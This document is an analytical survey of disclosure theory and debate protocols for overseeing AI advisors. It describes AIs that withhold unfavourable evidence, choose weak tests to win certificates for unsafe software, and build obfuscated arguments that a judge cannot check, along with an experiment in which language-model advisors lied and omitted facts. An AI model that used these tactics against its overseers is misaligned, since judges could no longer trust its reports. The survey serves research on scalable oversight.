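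Suppose an enforceable rule makes the AI report any result it obtains. If the AI reports nothing, the judge knows it didn't run the test and rates it 3. If the AI runs the test, its rating will equal the score, which also averages 3. Testing doesn't raise its average rating, so the AI won't run the test if doing so takes even slight effort, and the judge's loss stays at 2.

Matthews and Postlewaite (1984), in *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure*, studied sellers who can test their own products. A seller who would have to reveal the results may avoid testing, while one who is free to hide them may test and then reveal everything. Xu and Suen (2012), in *Investment in Concealable Information*, trace an advisor's reluctance to search to the fact that evidence can't change the judge's belief on average. In their model, when hiding evidence costs less, the advisor searches more, and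 the judge may learn more.

The effect of a reporting rule also depends on the decision. If the judge approves only software with an expected score of at least 4, it always rejects untested software. A test gives the AI a 40% chance of approval, so the AI will test even if it has to report the result. If an expected score of 3 is enough, the judge always approves untested software, and a test that the AI has to report can only hurt its chances.

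The tamper-proof log described earlier has the same drawback as a reporting rule. It shows when no test was run, and untested software then gets a 3. A developer who keeps such a log should therefore also decide which tests the AI must run.

If the AI can also choose the kind of test, it may prefer one that reveals little. *Test Design* finds that simple pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate when sellers choose what information a test provides. A regulator could make the market better informed by raising the standard for a pass.

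### Secret tests and weak certificates

In Escudé's model of secret testing, the judge learns everything the advisor discovered, but the advisor may choose to discover very little.

Escudé's main example can describe a program that has a 25% chance of being safe. The judge rejects it if that chance is below 40%, allows limited use if it is between 40% and 80%, and allows general use if it is 80% or more. These decisions are worth 0, 1 and 3 to the AI. The AI secretly chooses a test and can then stay silent or present a certificate. It can present the certificate only if its findings put the chance that the program is safe at 50% or more. The certificate doesn't show the exact figure, so the judge can't use it to tell an AI that found 50% from one that found 80%.

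If the judge could see which test the AI chose, the AI would pick one that either proves the program unsafe or, 31% of the time, raises the chance that it is safe to exactly 80%. But if the choice is secret and the judge takes a certificate to mean an 80% chance of safety, the AI can switch to a weaker test that raises the chance only to 75% but does so more often, a third of the time. It gains by weakening the test further until its findings only just qualify for the certificate. The judge expects this and correctly takes the certificate to mean a 50% chance of safety.

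The table shows how the outcome changes with the certificate. The last column gives the judge's quadratic loss as a percentage of the loss with no advice.

| What the certificate proves about the chance of safety | How often the AI obtains it | AI's average payoff | Judge's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 67% |
| At least 90% | 28% | 0.83 | 13% |
| 100% | 25% | 0.75 | 0% |

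The AI prefers the 90% certificate to the 50% one, so better verification can help both sides. The judge does best if the AI can certify only conclusive good news, because the AI then has to find out the whole truth. If a 90% certificate were also available, the AI would settle for that.

Full disclosure of what the AI found also requires a certificate strong enough to persuade a sceptical judge. If the only certificate proved a chance of at least 30%, such a judge would still reject the program. Escudé shows that in such cases there is an equilibrium in which the advisor learns nothing and reveals nothing, and no other equilibrium is better for the advisor.

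### Paying for a search on both sides

So far the AI could settle the question with one test. But often the judge needs evidence on both sides, and each side requires its own search. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, argue that two opposed advocates can be cheaper to motivate than one neutral investigator. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003), in *Sequential Advocacy*, restate the model and extend it to searches that take time.

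Suppose a company can expand its use of a program, withdraw it, or leave things as they are. A search for reasons to expand succeeds 40% of the time, and so does a separate search for reasons to withdraw. If the searches find evidence on only one side, the company acts on it. If they find evidence on both sides or neither, it leaves things as they are. Each search costs the investigator 1, and the company can base pay only on its final decision. For now, nobody can hide evidence.

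If the company pays a lone investigator whenever it makes a change, the investigator has a reason to search one side, which gives a 40% chance of being paid. Searching both sides raises that chance only to 48%, because the second search can produce a reason for change when the first fails, but it can also cancel what the first one found. For the extra 8 percentage points to cover the second search's cost of 1, the company has to pay 12.5 for a change. It then pays 6 on average, although the two searches cost only 2.

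The company could instead hire one advocate for expansion and one for withdrawal, and pay each only if its side wins. An advocate wins if it finds evidence and the other doesn't, which happens 24% of the time. A payment of about 4.17 for a win is enough to make an advocate search. Each advocate receives 1 on average, so the company pays 2 in total, a third of what the lone investigator costs.

The advantage grows as evidence becomes easier to find. If each search succeeds at least half the time, a second search doesn't raise the lone investigator's chance of being paid, so no scheme that bases pay on the decision and never charges the investigator will make it search for evidence on both sides.

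This argument for advocates assumes that the company cannot pay directly for evidence. If it could pay 2.5 for each piece, a lone investigator would search both sides for an average payment of 2. A developer can do the same when training an AI, by rewarding it for each fault or strength it reports that a checker confirms. If the AI's reward depends only on the final verdict, Dewatripont and Tirole's argument applies.

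Timing can make advocates more expensive. Beniers and colleagues consider two advocates who search at the same time over two periods. If the first period produces evidence for expansion, the advocate for withdrawal can no longer win and can at best preserve the status quo. It will keep searching only if the company also pays for that outcome, but an advocate might then be paid without having searched, so the company ends up paying more than the searches cost.

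If the second advocate starts after the first has finished, the company can adjust the second advocate's pay to what the first one found. It can pay 2.5 for blocking an expansion if the first advocate found a case for expanding, or 2.5 for a withdrawal if not. This avoids the extra payments but slows the decision.

### When an opponent discourages the search

Dewatripont and Tirole's advocates care only about their pay, which the company designs. *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2017) studies experts who already want to move the judge's belief in a particular direction, and a judge who can't commit to a payment scheme. They found that adding an expert, whether an ally or an opponent, can reduce the others' search so much that the judge learns less.

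This can happen in a simple example. A piece of software is equally likely to be good or bad. A quick search has a 60% chance of finding proof of which it is, and a thorough search has an 80% chance. The AI's payoff is the judge's estimate of the probability that the software is good, minus 0.07 if the AI searched thoroughly. The judge can't see which search the AI made or whether it found anything.

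A lone AI makes the thorough search. The judge expects this, so if the AI stays silent, the judge puts the chance that the software is good at only 1/6. The thorough search finds the truth 20 percentage points more often, and half of all software is good, so the search increases the AI's chance of having proof that the software is good by 10 percentage points. Proof raises the judge's estimate from 1/6 to 1. The extra effort therefore raises the estimate by 0.083 on average, which is enough to make it worthwhile for the AI.

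Now there is also an opponent, which has the same two options and wants a low estimate. If neither advisor shows anything, the judge has no reason to suspect one more than the other, so the estimate is 1/2. Proof that the software is good therefore raises the estimate by only 1/2. The extra effort is worth 0.05, less than its cost, so both advisors make the quick search.

The table gives the judge's average quadratic loss, which would be 0.25 with no advice. The naive judge always answers silence with 1/2.

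| Advisors | Judge who reads silence correctly | Naive judge |
|---|---|---|
| One AI | 0.083 (thorough search) | 0.175 (quick search) |
| Two opponents | 0.100 (quick searches) | 0.100 (quick searches) |

The sceptical judge does worse with an opponent because the AI has less to lose by staying silent. Kartik and colleagues explain that an expert with good news expects the other experts' messages to correct the judge's suspicion, at least partly, so the expert loses less by not looking for that news. A naive judge isn't suspicious of silence, so adding an opponent doesn't reduce the AI's effort, and the opponent still supplies the facts the AI would hide.

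The sceptical judge's disadvantage depends on the cost of searching. If the thorough search cost less than 0.05, both opponents would choose it, and the loss would fall to 0.05 for either judge.

A judge might also get more effort from a single advisor by choosing one that disagrees with the judge. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) models an advisor that has the same goals as the judge but starts with a different opinion. An advisor that disagrees more has a stronger incentive to search, partly to persuade the judge and partly because the judge would be suspicious if it disclosed nothing. But it also hides more of what it finds.

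### Opponents who choose their tests in public

The incentives change again if the judge can see which test each advisor chose and what it showed. In the yes-or-no audit, for example, the AI got 60% of programs approved by designing a test that reported only whether the score was 3 or higher. An opponent that wants rejections could add a test that shows whether the score is exactly 3. The judge would then approve only the programs that deserved it, and approvals would fall to 40%.

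In 2017, Gentzkow and Kamenica showed that competition can't reduce what the judge learns if each advisor, whatever the others reveal, can bring about any more informative outcome on its own. This general condition requires advisors to have a very flexible choice of tests, including the ability to design a test around another advisor's results, as the opponent did when it separated the 3s from the rest.

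Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, showed that full disclosure can still occur without this flexibility. Their advisors choose tests at the same time, and the tests' errors are independent of each other. Anything one advisor gains, the others lose. With such preferences, the judge nearly always learns enough to make the right decision.

Either advisor can choose to reveal everything, so in equilibrium neither does worse than it would under full disclosure. Because one side's gain is the other's loss, neither can do better either. If the judge were left unsure in a way that helped one side, the other could gain by running a more decisive test. The judge can therefore remain unsure only where the uncertainty doesn't affect either advisor's payoff.

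Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor example shows how much an opponent can improve a court's decisions. The court is right about 70 defendants out of 100 whether it acquits everyone or relies on the investigation the prosecutor chooses. If a defence lawyer can commission a separate investigation, every equilibrium in Ravindran and Cui's model reveals who is guilty.

Yachbes and Tardos show that advice from their AI, which wants "yes" guesses and has no opponent, can close at most half of the gap between the human's score without advice and a perfect score. The gain is much smaller if the facts are nearly independent of one another.

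The exception to Ravindran and Cui's result is an advisor whose payoff is linear in the judge's belief. They call this a knife-edge case, but the original audit is an example. The AI's reward is the rating, which averages 3 whatever tests anyone runs, so the AI and an opponent that wants low ratings are both indifferent to testing. If a test costs anything, neither will run one, and the judge's loss stays at 2, whereas it fell to 0 when the same two advisors already knew the score.

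If the advisors have only a few tests to choose from, the result can also fail, and competition may even reduce what the judge learns. A version of the result still holds if each advisor has one basic test that it can repeat any number of times, as when a company decides how many clinical trials to pay for.

Advisors who are rivals but not exact opposites may not disclose everything. In *Multi-Sender Persuasion*, Hossain, Wang and colleagues (2024) proved that an equilibrium with full disclosure exists under fairly mild conditions, but there may be others. Even working out one advisor's best plan is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every large case. They therefore trained neural networks to search for stable outcomes, and found some that were better for the advisors than full disclosure. AI advisors that learn by trial and error might also settle on such outcomes.

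### AIs with different biases

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) studies AIs that partly share the user's goals but are each biased in their own way. In its example, a doctor consults several medical AIs, each sponsored by a drug company. Every AI prefers the right treatment, other things being equal, but also wants the doctor to prescribe its sponsor's drug.

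Suppose one of two drugs, X and Y, is right for the patient. In this made-up example, prescribing the right drug is worth 0.6 to the doctor and to each AI. The first AI also gets 0.4 whenever the doctor prescribes X, and the second gets 0.4 whenever the doctor prescribes Y, so neither AI has the same goals as the doctor. But the average of their payoffs is 0.6 for the right drug plus 0.2 for either drug. Since the 0.2 is the same for both drugs, the average is highest when the doctor prescribes the right one.

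Collina and colleagues' condition generalises this example. There must be weights *w*₁, ..., *w*ₖ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that for every action *a* and every state of the world *y*,

|*w*₁*U*₁(*a*, *y*) + ... + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ ε

Here *U*ᵢ is the utility of the *i*th AI, *u* is the user's utility, and all utilities lie between 0 and 1. ε measures how far the best mix of AIs is from the user's goals, and is 0 in the example. If there were a third drug, Z, with no AI to represent it, the average would favour X and Y by 0.2. Adjusting the constant can spread this error evenly, which makes ε 0.1.

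The companies that build the AIs commit to how their models will respond, as a company does when it releases a fixed model. The user knows how each model behaves, talks to them, and then acts. All the models have the same information. Collina and colleagues prove three results about the equilibria among the companies:

1. Suppose an AI with exactly the user's goals could lead the user to the best action. Then in every equilibrium, the user's expected utility is at most 2ε below what that aligned AI would provide.
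2. Suppose the user doesn't act strategically, reports their beliefs honestly, and chooses better actions more often but not always. A similar guarantee holds if an aligned AI could teach the user roughly how good each action is.
3. Suppose the user tries out all the AIs and then relies only on the best one. The user still does nearly as well as with an aligned AI, with no further assumptions about how the facts and the available information are distributed.

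The proof of the first result is short. If any one of the AIs switched to the advice an aligned AI would give, the user would take the best action. In equilibrium no AI gains from switching, so the switch doesn't raise any weighted average of their utilities. One such average is within ε of the user's utility, apart from a constant, so the switch can't raise the user's utility by more than 2ε.

The second result gives a strong guarantee only when the advice is very accurate. Suppose the user has two possible actions and wants to lose at most 0.05 from sometimes choosing the worse one, and at most another 0.05 from imprecise estimates. The bounds in the proof then require each action's estimated value to be within about 0.001 of the truth. Actual losses may be smaller than these bounds.

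Collina and colleagues also tested whether a mix of models can come close to a person's goals. In one experiment, a language model with a handwritten prompt played the human and judged 1,000 ethical scenarios. The researchers created up to 100 AI advisors by having a model rephrase that prompt. In the second, they compared 100 such advisors with the average ratings people gave to films. The third used survey answers from real people and from language models. In all three, the best mix was substantially closer to the human answers than the best single model was.

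A single model counts as a mix, so the best mix can't do worse than any single model. Only the size of the improvement is informative. The theorems also require the error to be small for every action in every state, which a good fit on a sample of questions doesn't guarantee.

In another simulation, AIs repeatedly adjusted their behaviour to one another while competing to be the one the user chose. In every equilibrium, the user did at least as well as the theory predicted, and sometimes much better.

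### Biases that all the models share

The guarantee weakens if the AIs are biased in the same direction. Suppose the maker of X sponsors both medical AIs. Every mix then favours X by 0.4, and ε rises to 0.2. An aligned AI would give the doctor a utility of 0.6, so the theorem guarantees only 0.2, which is less than the 0.3 the doctor could expect from picking a drug at random. Adding more AIs with the same sponsor would not improve the guarantee.

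Collina and colleagues suggest that the condition could also hold because developers aim for the user's goals and miss them in random directions. With enough models, the errors would average out. If each model had a typical random error of 0.2, the average of 100 independent models would have a typical error of about 0.02. But if all of them also overvalued the same action by 0.1, that error would remain. Models might share such errors because developers trained them on similar data or rewarded them for pleasing similar raters.

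The ethics experiment couldn't detect a bias common to language models, because a language model also played the human. The survey experiment is a better test, since it compared models with real people. The improvement there suggests that the models' opinions differed in useful ways, but it doesn't show what would happen on questions where all the models had learned to prefer the same answer.

Users can still get good advice when advisors fail the condition. The prosecutor and the defence lawyer fail it badly, since both care only about the verdict and no mix of their goals gives any weight to the truth. They still reveal the truth because their goals are exactly opposed.

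A shared bias can also be harmless when the AIs hold verifiable evidence, because unraveling still works if a sceptical judge knows about the bias. An unnoticed bias is more dangerous, because the judge can't allow for it and no AI has a reason to reveal what the others leave out.

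## Arguments too long to check: one prover or two

So far, the judge has understood any piece of evidence as soon as an advisor showed it. But the evidence that a program is safe may be an argument with a million steps, and a judge who could follow any single step may not have time to read them all. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, give the example of a language model that drafts legal contracts. Misplaced commas in legal texts have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, but paying experts to read every draft closely would be too expensive.

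Computer scientists study this problem with interactive proofs, in which an untrusted prover with a lot of computing power tries to convince a verifier with much less. Here the AI is the prover and the judge is the verifier. A protocol is *complete* if an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim. It is *sound* if no prover has more than a small chance of convincing the verifier of a false one. Soundness holds whatever the prover wants, so the judge no longer has to know which outcome the AI prefers.

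### What a limited judge can decide

Suppose a program has 100 on/off settings, which allow about 10³⁰ combinations, and the judge has time to try only a few. The AI can prove that the program can crash by giving the judge one combination that crashes it to try. NP is the class of questions for which a "yes" answer has a short, easily checked proof.

Now suppose the AI claims that exactly 5,000 combinations crash the program. It could list those, but not the 10³⁰ others, and nobody knows a general way to write a short proof of such a count. With an opponent, the judge can check the claim. The AI says that 3,000 of the crashes happen with setting 1 on and 2,000 with it off. If the total is wrong, at least one of these numbers is wrong, and the opponent picks a wrong one. The AI then splits that number by setting 2, and so on. After 100 rounds, only one combination is left, and the judge runs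 the program once to see who is right.

Irving and colleagues describe this procedure for counting prime numbers, and a similar one for long computations. In the second, the AI states the result at the halfway point, the opponent picks the half that contains an error, and they repeat this until they disagree about a single step. A million-step computation takes 20 rounds. Irving and colleagues proved that two perfect debaters can lead a limited judge to the right answer on any question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can settle with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

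Shamir proved in 1992 that a single prover can also cover PSPACE if the judge asks random questions. The method turns the claim into algebra. Suppose a program has only two settings, *x* and *y*, each 0 or 1, and crashes only when *x* = 1 and *y* = 0. The formula *x*(1 − *y*) equals 1 for that combination and 0 for the other three, so its values add up to 1, the number of crashes. An AI falsely claims that the total is 0.

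1. The judge asks for the sum over both values of *y*, written as a formula in *x*. The true answer is *x*. But its values at 0 and 1 add up to 1, which contradicts the AI's claim, so the AI has to give a false formula, such as 0 for every *x*.
2. The judge picks a random number for *x*, say 7. The AI must now defend a sum of 0, although the true sum at *x* = 7 is 7.
3. The judge asks for the formula in *y* at *x* = 7. The true answer is 7(1 − *y*), but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 7, so the AI has to lie again. Suppose it answers 0 for every *y*.
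4. The judge picks a random number for *y*, say 4, and works out the original formula, which gives 7(1 − 4) = −21. The AI's formula gives 0, which exposes the lie.

Each false formula describes a straight line that meets the true line at most once, so the AI avoids detection only if the judge picks the point where they meet. If the judge picks from 1,000 numbers each time, the chance of this is at most 1 in 500. With 100 settings, the judge needs 100 rounds. More complicated crash rules give curves instead of lines, but the method still works.

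### What the honest side has to compute

These results assume that provers have unlimited computing power. With 100 settings, the honest prover in the algebraic method may have to add up about 10³⁰ values. The honest opponent in the debate may have to do the same, since it needs the true counts to know which of the AI's numbers is wrong. One prover and two debaters can settle the same questions in theory, but a real AI might be unable to defend a true answer under either arrangement.

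Researchers therefore look for doubly efficient protocols, in which the honest prover does little more work than the computation itself requires and the verifier does far less. *Towards a Doubly Efficient IP=PSPACE* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) recently extended single-prover protocols of this kind to PSPACE computations that take about *n*^(log *n*) steps on an input of length *n*. This number grows faster than any fixed power of *n* but is far smaller than the 2ⁿ combinations of *n* settings.

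The judge's task also differs between the two arrangements. In the algebraic method, the judge evaluated the crash rule at *x* = 7 and *y* = 4, although the settings can only be 0 or 1. The judge can do this when the rule is a known formula. But the only way to test whether a contract clause is fair may be to ask a person, and a value of 7 doesn't correspond to any clause a person could assess. Computer scientists call a source of answers that they can query but not look inside an oracle. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras point out that the theorem that one prover covers PSPACE is false for computations that consult an arbitrary oracle. Debate still works because it ends in an ordinary question that a person can answer.

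### Doubly-efficient debate

In the protocol from Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2024 paper, the AI writes out its whole computation, the opponent points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. If the AI needs *T* steps to solve the problem, the honest side needs only about *T* log *T* steps to win, even against a dishonest side with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the computation is.

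The judge also reads very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits the judge needs to read. For a calculation with about a million elementary operations, 23 bits are enough. Twenty of them identify the operation the opponent disputes, and the other three give its claimed output and its two inputs.

The 2024 paper also covers judgements that vary from person to person. In its example, an AI reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out one study as flawed. The AI has to predict what share of people would agree with leaving it out, say three quarters. If the opponent objects, the judge polls people and compares the result with the prediction.

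This version works efficiently only if small errors in these predictions have a small effect on the final answer. Small errors change an average only slightly, but if the question is whether an odd or even number of people said yes, one changed answer reverses the result. The number of human judgements, though fixed, may also be very large. With the constants in the published protocol, settling one disputed step takes about 20 million ratings even in a favourable case, although a tighter analysis might reduce this.

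The AI must also write out an argument that people could check from beginning to end if they had the time. An expert may be right to trust a conclusion without being able to produce such an argument.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Debate by recursion avoids writing out the whole argument, but it requires the opponent to know which part is wrong. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people and found that a dishonest debater could often keep the opponent from knowing this by making what they call an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that the argument's conclusion is false, but neither can find its fatal flaw.

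Their simplest illustration uses a very large number that is the product of two unknown primes. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime, but finding its factors would take far too long. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factor below some value *X* and none above *X*, so it must be prime. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but can't tell which, and splitting the range further doesn't help.

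Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to fool a judge, but they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. To build one, a dishonest debater looks for a related sub-claim that has about an even chance of being true even if the answer is wrong, and argues that it supports the answer. After many such steps, the debater has probably assumed enough false claims to defend almost anything, without knowing which ones are false.

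The judge can't reject every long argument in which the opponent suspects a flaw, because a dishonest opponent can claim to suspect one in a sound argument. The opponent's failure to find a flaw doesn't prove much on its own either. Suppose half of all long arguments are flawed. If the opponent finds an existing flaw 90% of the time, an argument that survives has only a 9% chance of being flawed. If the opponent finds it 1% of the time, the chance is still almost 50%. An opponent may fail to show a flaw because it couldn't find one, just as an advisor may disclose nothing because it has nothing to disclose.

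*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the opponent's task. The AI still breaks its claim into sub-claims, but the opponent, now called the estimator, only has to say how likely each one is to be true. The AI then picks an estimate and says whether it is too high or too low. It gains if it is right and loses if it is wrong, in proportion to the estimate's error.

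Suppose an argument needs all ten of its sub-claims to be true, and one is false, but neither side knows which. The estimator predicts that exactly one is false, which defeats the conclusion, and gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the AI claims that one of these estimates is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so it gains nothing on average. An honest AI that knew all ten were true would gain 0.1 every time.

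The protocol has two main assumptions:

- *Provability.* An honest AI can correctly answer every sub-claim that might come up, so it really does know why its answer is right.
- *Stability.* Small doubts about the sub-claims must add up to only a small doubt about the conclusion. If each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion may be wrong with probability at most ρε, for some fairly small number ρ. An argument that needs all ten sub-claims has a ρ of 10.

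If a true answer has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects it. The estimator can still defeat false arguments that are unstable, so instability makes the protocol less useful but not unsafe. The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and a July 2026 revision corrected this.

Under the theorem, the estimator needs computing power "comparable" to the AI's, but "comparable" is a loose term here. For *q* sub-claims per step, the bound on the estimator's work includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), which is 64 for two sub-claims and about a billion for ten. The guarantee against false answers also holds only on average over many questions, and the estimator's winning strategy depends on how the AI argues.

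### One prover and random checks

In *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), Chen, Kalai and Xi object that debate needs two equally able AIs, one of them truthful, and that developers may not have such a pair. They ask when a single prover is enough for a computation that consults human judgement or another oracle.

It can't always be enough. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no efficient single-prover protocol covers all such computations. If the result depends on every one of a million unpredictable answers, the judge has to check all of them. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the computation is *robust*, meaning that its result stays the same if at most a small share ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. Their fastest protocol for this case has three steps:

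1. The AI carries out the computation and records every question it asks the oracle, along with the answer. It sends the judge a short cryptographic fingerprint of this record, which prevents it from changing an entry later.
2. It gives a short cryptographic proof that the recorded answers lead to the claimed result.
3. The judge picks 2/ε entries at random, asks the AI to reveal them, and puts the same questions to the oracle. A single wrong answer is enough for rejection.

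If ε is 1%, the judge checks 200 answers, whether the record contains ten thousand or ten million. An AI that got more than 1% of the answers wrong would have about a 13% chance of passing. Running the protocol three times, with 600 checks in all, reduces that chance to about 0.2%.

This protocol is secure only against an AI that can't break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues also give versions that are secure against an AI with unlimited computing power, but the judge's computer then has to do more work as the record grows.

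A different protocol needs no robustness and only one question to the oracle, if the oracle's answers follow a polynomial of fairly low degree. Chen and colleagues suggest that a database such as the web could be put into this form. But the judge must then look up a value at a random point, like the crash rule at *x* = 7. That value generally depends on every entry in the database, so the judge would need a trusted source for it.

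Robustness seems natural for questions of human judgement, because a result that a few mistaken raters could reverse would not mean much. Chen and colleagues suggest making more tasks robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer, but they haven't worked out how much this can help. They also haven't tested the protocols or established which real oversight tasks are robust. The judge must know the instructions for the computation, even if carrying them out would take too long, so the protocols don't cover tasks that people don't know how to do.

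Safety questions often depend on a single fact. If one module out of 10,000 has an exploitable flaw, 200 random checks have a 2% chance of finding it. Repeating each judgement would make the answers more reliable, but the verdict would still depend on that module. An opponent that knows about the flaw can point to it.

### Requiring arguments that survive small errors

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) adds random checks to debate. The AI breaks its claim into sub-claims and says which are true. The opponent can win at once by showing that a few errors would overturn the conclusion. Otherwise, the opponent picks a sub-claim at random, with more important ones more likely to be picked, and the debate continues on that sub-claim until it reaches a single claim the judge can check.

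In their example, a claim holds if most of the published papers on a topic are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and the AI says how many support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers are correct and support it, so the AI must be wrong to count any others.

| Papers the AI says support the claim | Fewest that must be wrong if the claim is false | Chance that one random check finds an error |
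|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% |
| 66 | 17 | 26% |
| 80 | 31 | 39% |
| 99 | 50 | 51% |

A limit on sensitivity rules out the argument in the first row but can allow the others. Li and colleagues measure sensitivity with a quantity equivalent to ρ in prover-estimator debate. An AI that gives a false answer loses with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*, where *d* is the number of levels in the argument. With ρ = 4 and five levels, this probability is about 1 in 1,000, so about 3,000 runs would catch a false answer 95% of the time. Checking the whole argument at 99 papers per level would take 9.5 billion checks.

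This improves on prover-estimator debate because the guarantee holds for every question, not only on average, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also proved that the work required can't be much lower. If human judgement is an oracle, an honest opponent and the judge together need a number of queries proportional to ρ^*d*, even if they can see the whole structure of the argument.

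The opponent in this protocol only has to measure how sensitive the argument is and choose at random, without identifying which sub-claims are false. A simple, trusted program could do this, so the protocol doesn't seem to need a second AI working against the first. But an opponent that can predict what people would say can save human time by running the thousands of trials itself and bringing the judge only the error it finds.

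### Judges who make mistakes while checking

In these protocols, the judge carries out every check correctly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, from September 2026, drops this assumption for a person who questions a single language model. The person accepts the model's claim once it passes enough checks, and rejects it if it fails one or time runs out. If each check has a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim, the paper bounds the chance that the person accepts one, whatever strategy the model uses.

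In its example, a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the organiser checks requirements at random. Suppose there are 20 requirements and one is violated. Each check then has a 5% chance of finding the conflict, so the organiser needs 59 checks to bring the risk of accepting the schedule below 5%. If the organiser also mistakenly sees a conflict in 1% of checks, a perfect schedule passes all 59 only 55% of the time. Checking all 20 requirements once would be better.

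Random checks work much better when each one has a good chance of exposing an error. If each check has a one-half chance, five checks cut the risk of accepting a false claim to about 3%, and a true claim still passes 95% of the time. Whether a person can oversee one AI this way depends largely on whether someone can design checks that are easy to carry out and likely to expose an error.

### What computation replaces, and what it doesn't

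In a single-prover protocol, the judge learns from what the AI manages to prove, whereas a sceptical judge in disclosure theory learns from what the advisor leaves out. The single-prover judge needs a precise statement of the question, a source of reliable answers for the checks, and an AI with enough computing power to defend the truth, but doesn't need to estimate how common each fact is or work out the AI's incentives.

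These protocols guarantee that an honest AI can prove a true claim, but not that an AI will choose to. Suppose an AI has an incentive to get unsafe software approved. Soundness prevents it from proving that the software is safe, but nothing makes it prove that the software is unsafe, so the judge sees only that a proof of safety is missing. If the judge knows that the AI could have proved safety for any safe program, the missing proof shows that the software is unsafe, as in unraveling. If the proof might have been too hard for the AI, the judge can't tell whether the AI was unable to prove safety or the software is unsafe, as in Dye's model. An opponent can remove this doubt by proving that the software is unsafe, but only if such a proof exists and the opponent can find it.

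## Language models as advisors and judges

Language models may not behave as disclosure theory assumes. Developers train them to be truthful, so as advisors they might disclose more than their incentives suggest. They might also overlook omissions when they act as judges, as many people do.

### A disclosure game between models

*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) came closest to testing this. In its game, MixTalk, one language model advises another, which acts as judge. Depending on the version, the advisor writes a candidate's job application, submits an insurance claim or sells a used car. The advisor knows 12 or 24 facts about the case, each scored from 0 to 4, and the judge has to estimate every score. The advisor can state any of the scores, truthfully or not, and can add a short persuasive note. For some facts, the advisor gains when the judge's estimate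 is high, and for others, when it is accurate.

The judge has tools for checking half of the facts, but it loses points for each check. It can run only two to four checks in the small games and three to eight in the large ones, and some of the tools are unreliable. If a reliable tool exposes a lie, the advisor loses everything it would have gained from persuasion in that round. The advisor also loses a little for each statement it makes, so it may omit a fact for an innocent reason.

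Mahmud and colleagues had five models play both roles against one another, with 90 rounds for each pairing at each size. The first two columns give the share of facts that each model left out as an advisor, weighted by how much each fact mattered to it. The last column gives each model's pessimism as a judge in the small games. Zero means the judge gave omitted facts their average value, as a naive judge would, and a positive number means the judge assumed they were worse than average.

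| Model | Left out of 12 facts | Left out of 24 facts | Pessimism as judge (12 facts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 8% | 50% | 0.10 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 9% | 54% | 0.08 |
| GPT-5-mini | 17% | 54% | 0.05 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52% | 77% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 52% | 60% | 0.03 |

With 24 facts, every advisor left out at least half. They may have omitted some facts only to avoid the cost of making statements. GPT-4.1-mini, the only one of the five that doesn't reason before answering, told almost no lies. The other four all misstated facts, including some that the judge could check.

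To isolate the effect of verifiability, Mahmud and colleagues replayed the game under two other sets of rules, with Grok as the advisor and GPT-5-mini as the judge. Under cheap talk, the advisor could say anything without penalty, and the judge couldn't check any of it. Under full verifiability, the judge learned the true value of every fact the advisor mentioned.

Grok lied and exaggerated much more under cheap talk. Under full verifiability, it almost stopped fabricating but left out unfavourable facts instead. GPT-5-mini's estimates were most accurate under full verifiability and least accurate under cheap talk. Disclosure theory predicts this shift from lying to omission, although we can't tell from a single pairing how common it is.

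### How the model judges read omissions

In the small games, all five judges were at least slightly pessimistic about omitted facts. They also seem to have been more suspicious of Gemini as an advisor. Gemini left out the most facts, gave the least convincing reasons and was one of the two weakest advisors. In the large games, the judges Kimi, Gemini and GPT-4.1-mini had pessimism between −0.02 and 0. On average, these three treated omitted facts as ordinary, even though advisors left out more than half of all facts.

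This doesn't prove that the models are naive. The instructions told judges to use the average value if they had no relevant information about an omitted fact, which is close to telling them to ignore the advisor's silence. Pessimism would also be a mistake for facts that the advisor wanted the judge to estimate accurately. A better test would leave out that instruction and measure pessimism only for facts that the advisor wanted the judge to overestimate.

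More worryingly, across the three sets of rules, GPT-5-mini's judgments of omissions became more pessimistic as statements became less verifiable. A sceptical judge would do the opposite, because silence is most suspicious when the advisor could easily have proved a good score. GPT-5-mini's judgments may reflect a general distrust of the advisor rather than reasoning about what each omission meant.

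Models that were good at leaving things out weren't necessarily good judges. Kimi was the second-best advisor overall but ranked fourth as a judge, while Gemini was the best judge and ranked fourth as an advisor. The judges' estimates were about equally accurate, and much of the difference in their scores came from how much they spent on checks. GPT-4.1-mini came last because it checked too much. Mahmud and colleagues later gave Grok a summary of how the most successful judges had used their tools. Grok learned to check more economically, which is a different skill from interpreting silence. In the large games, its spending on checks fell by 19% and its score rose by 6.5%, while its estimates were no less accurate.

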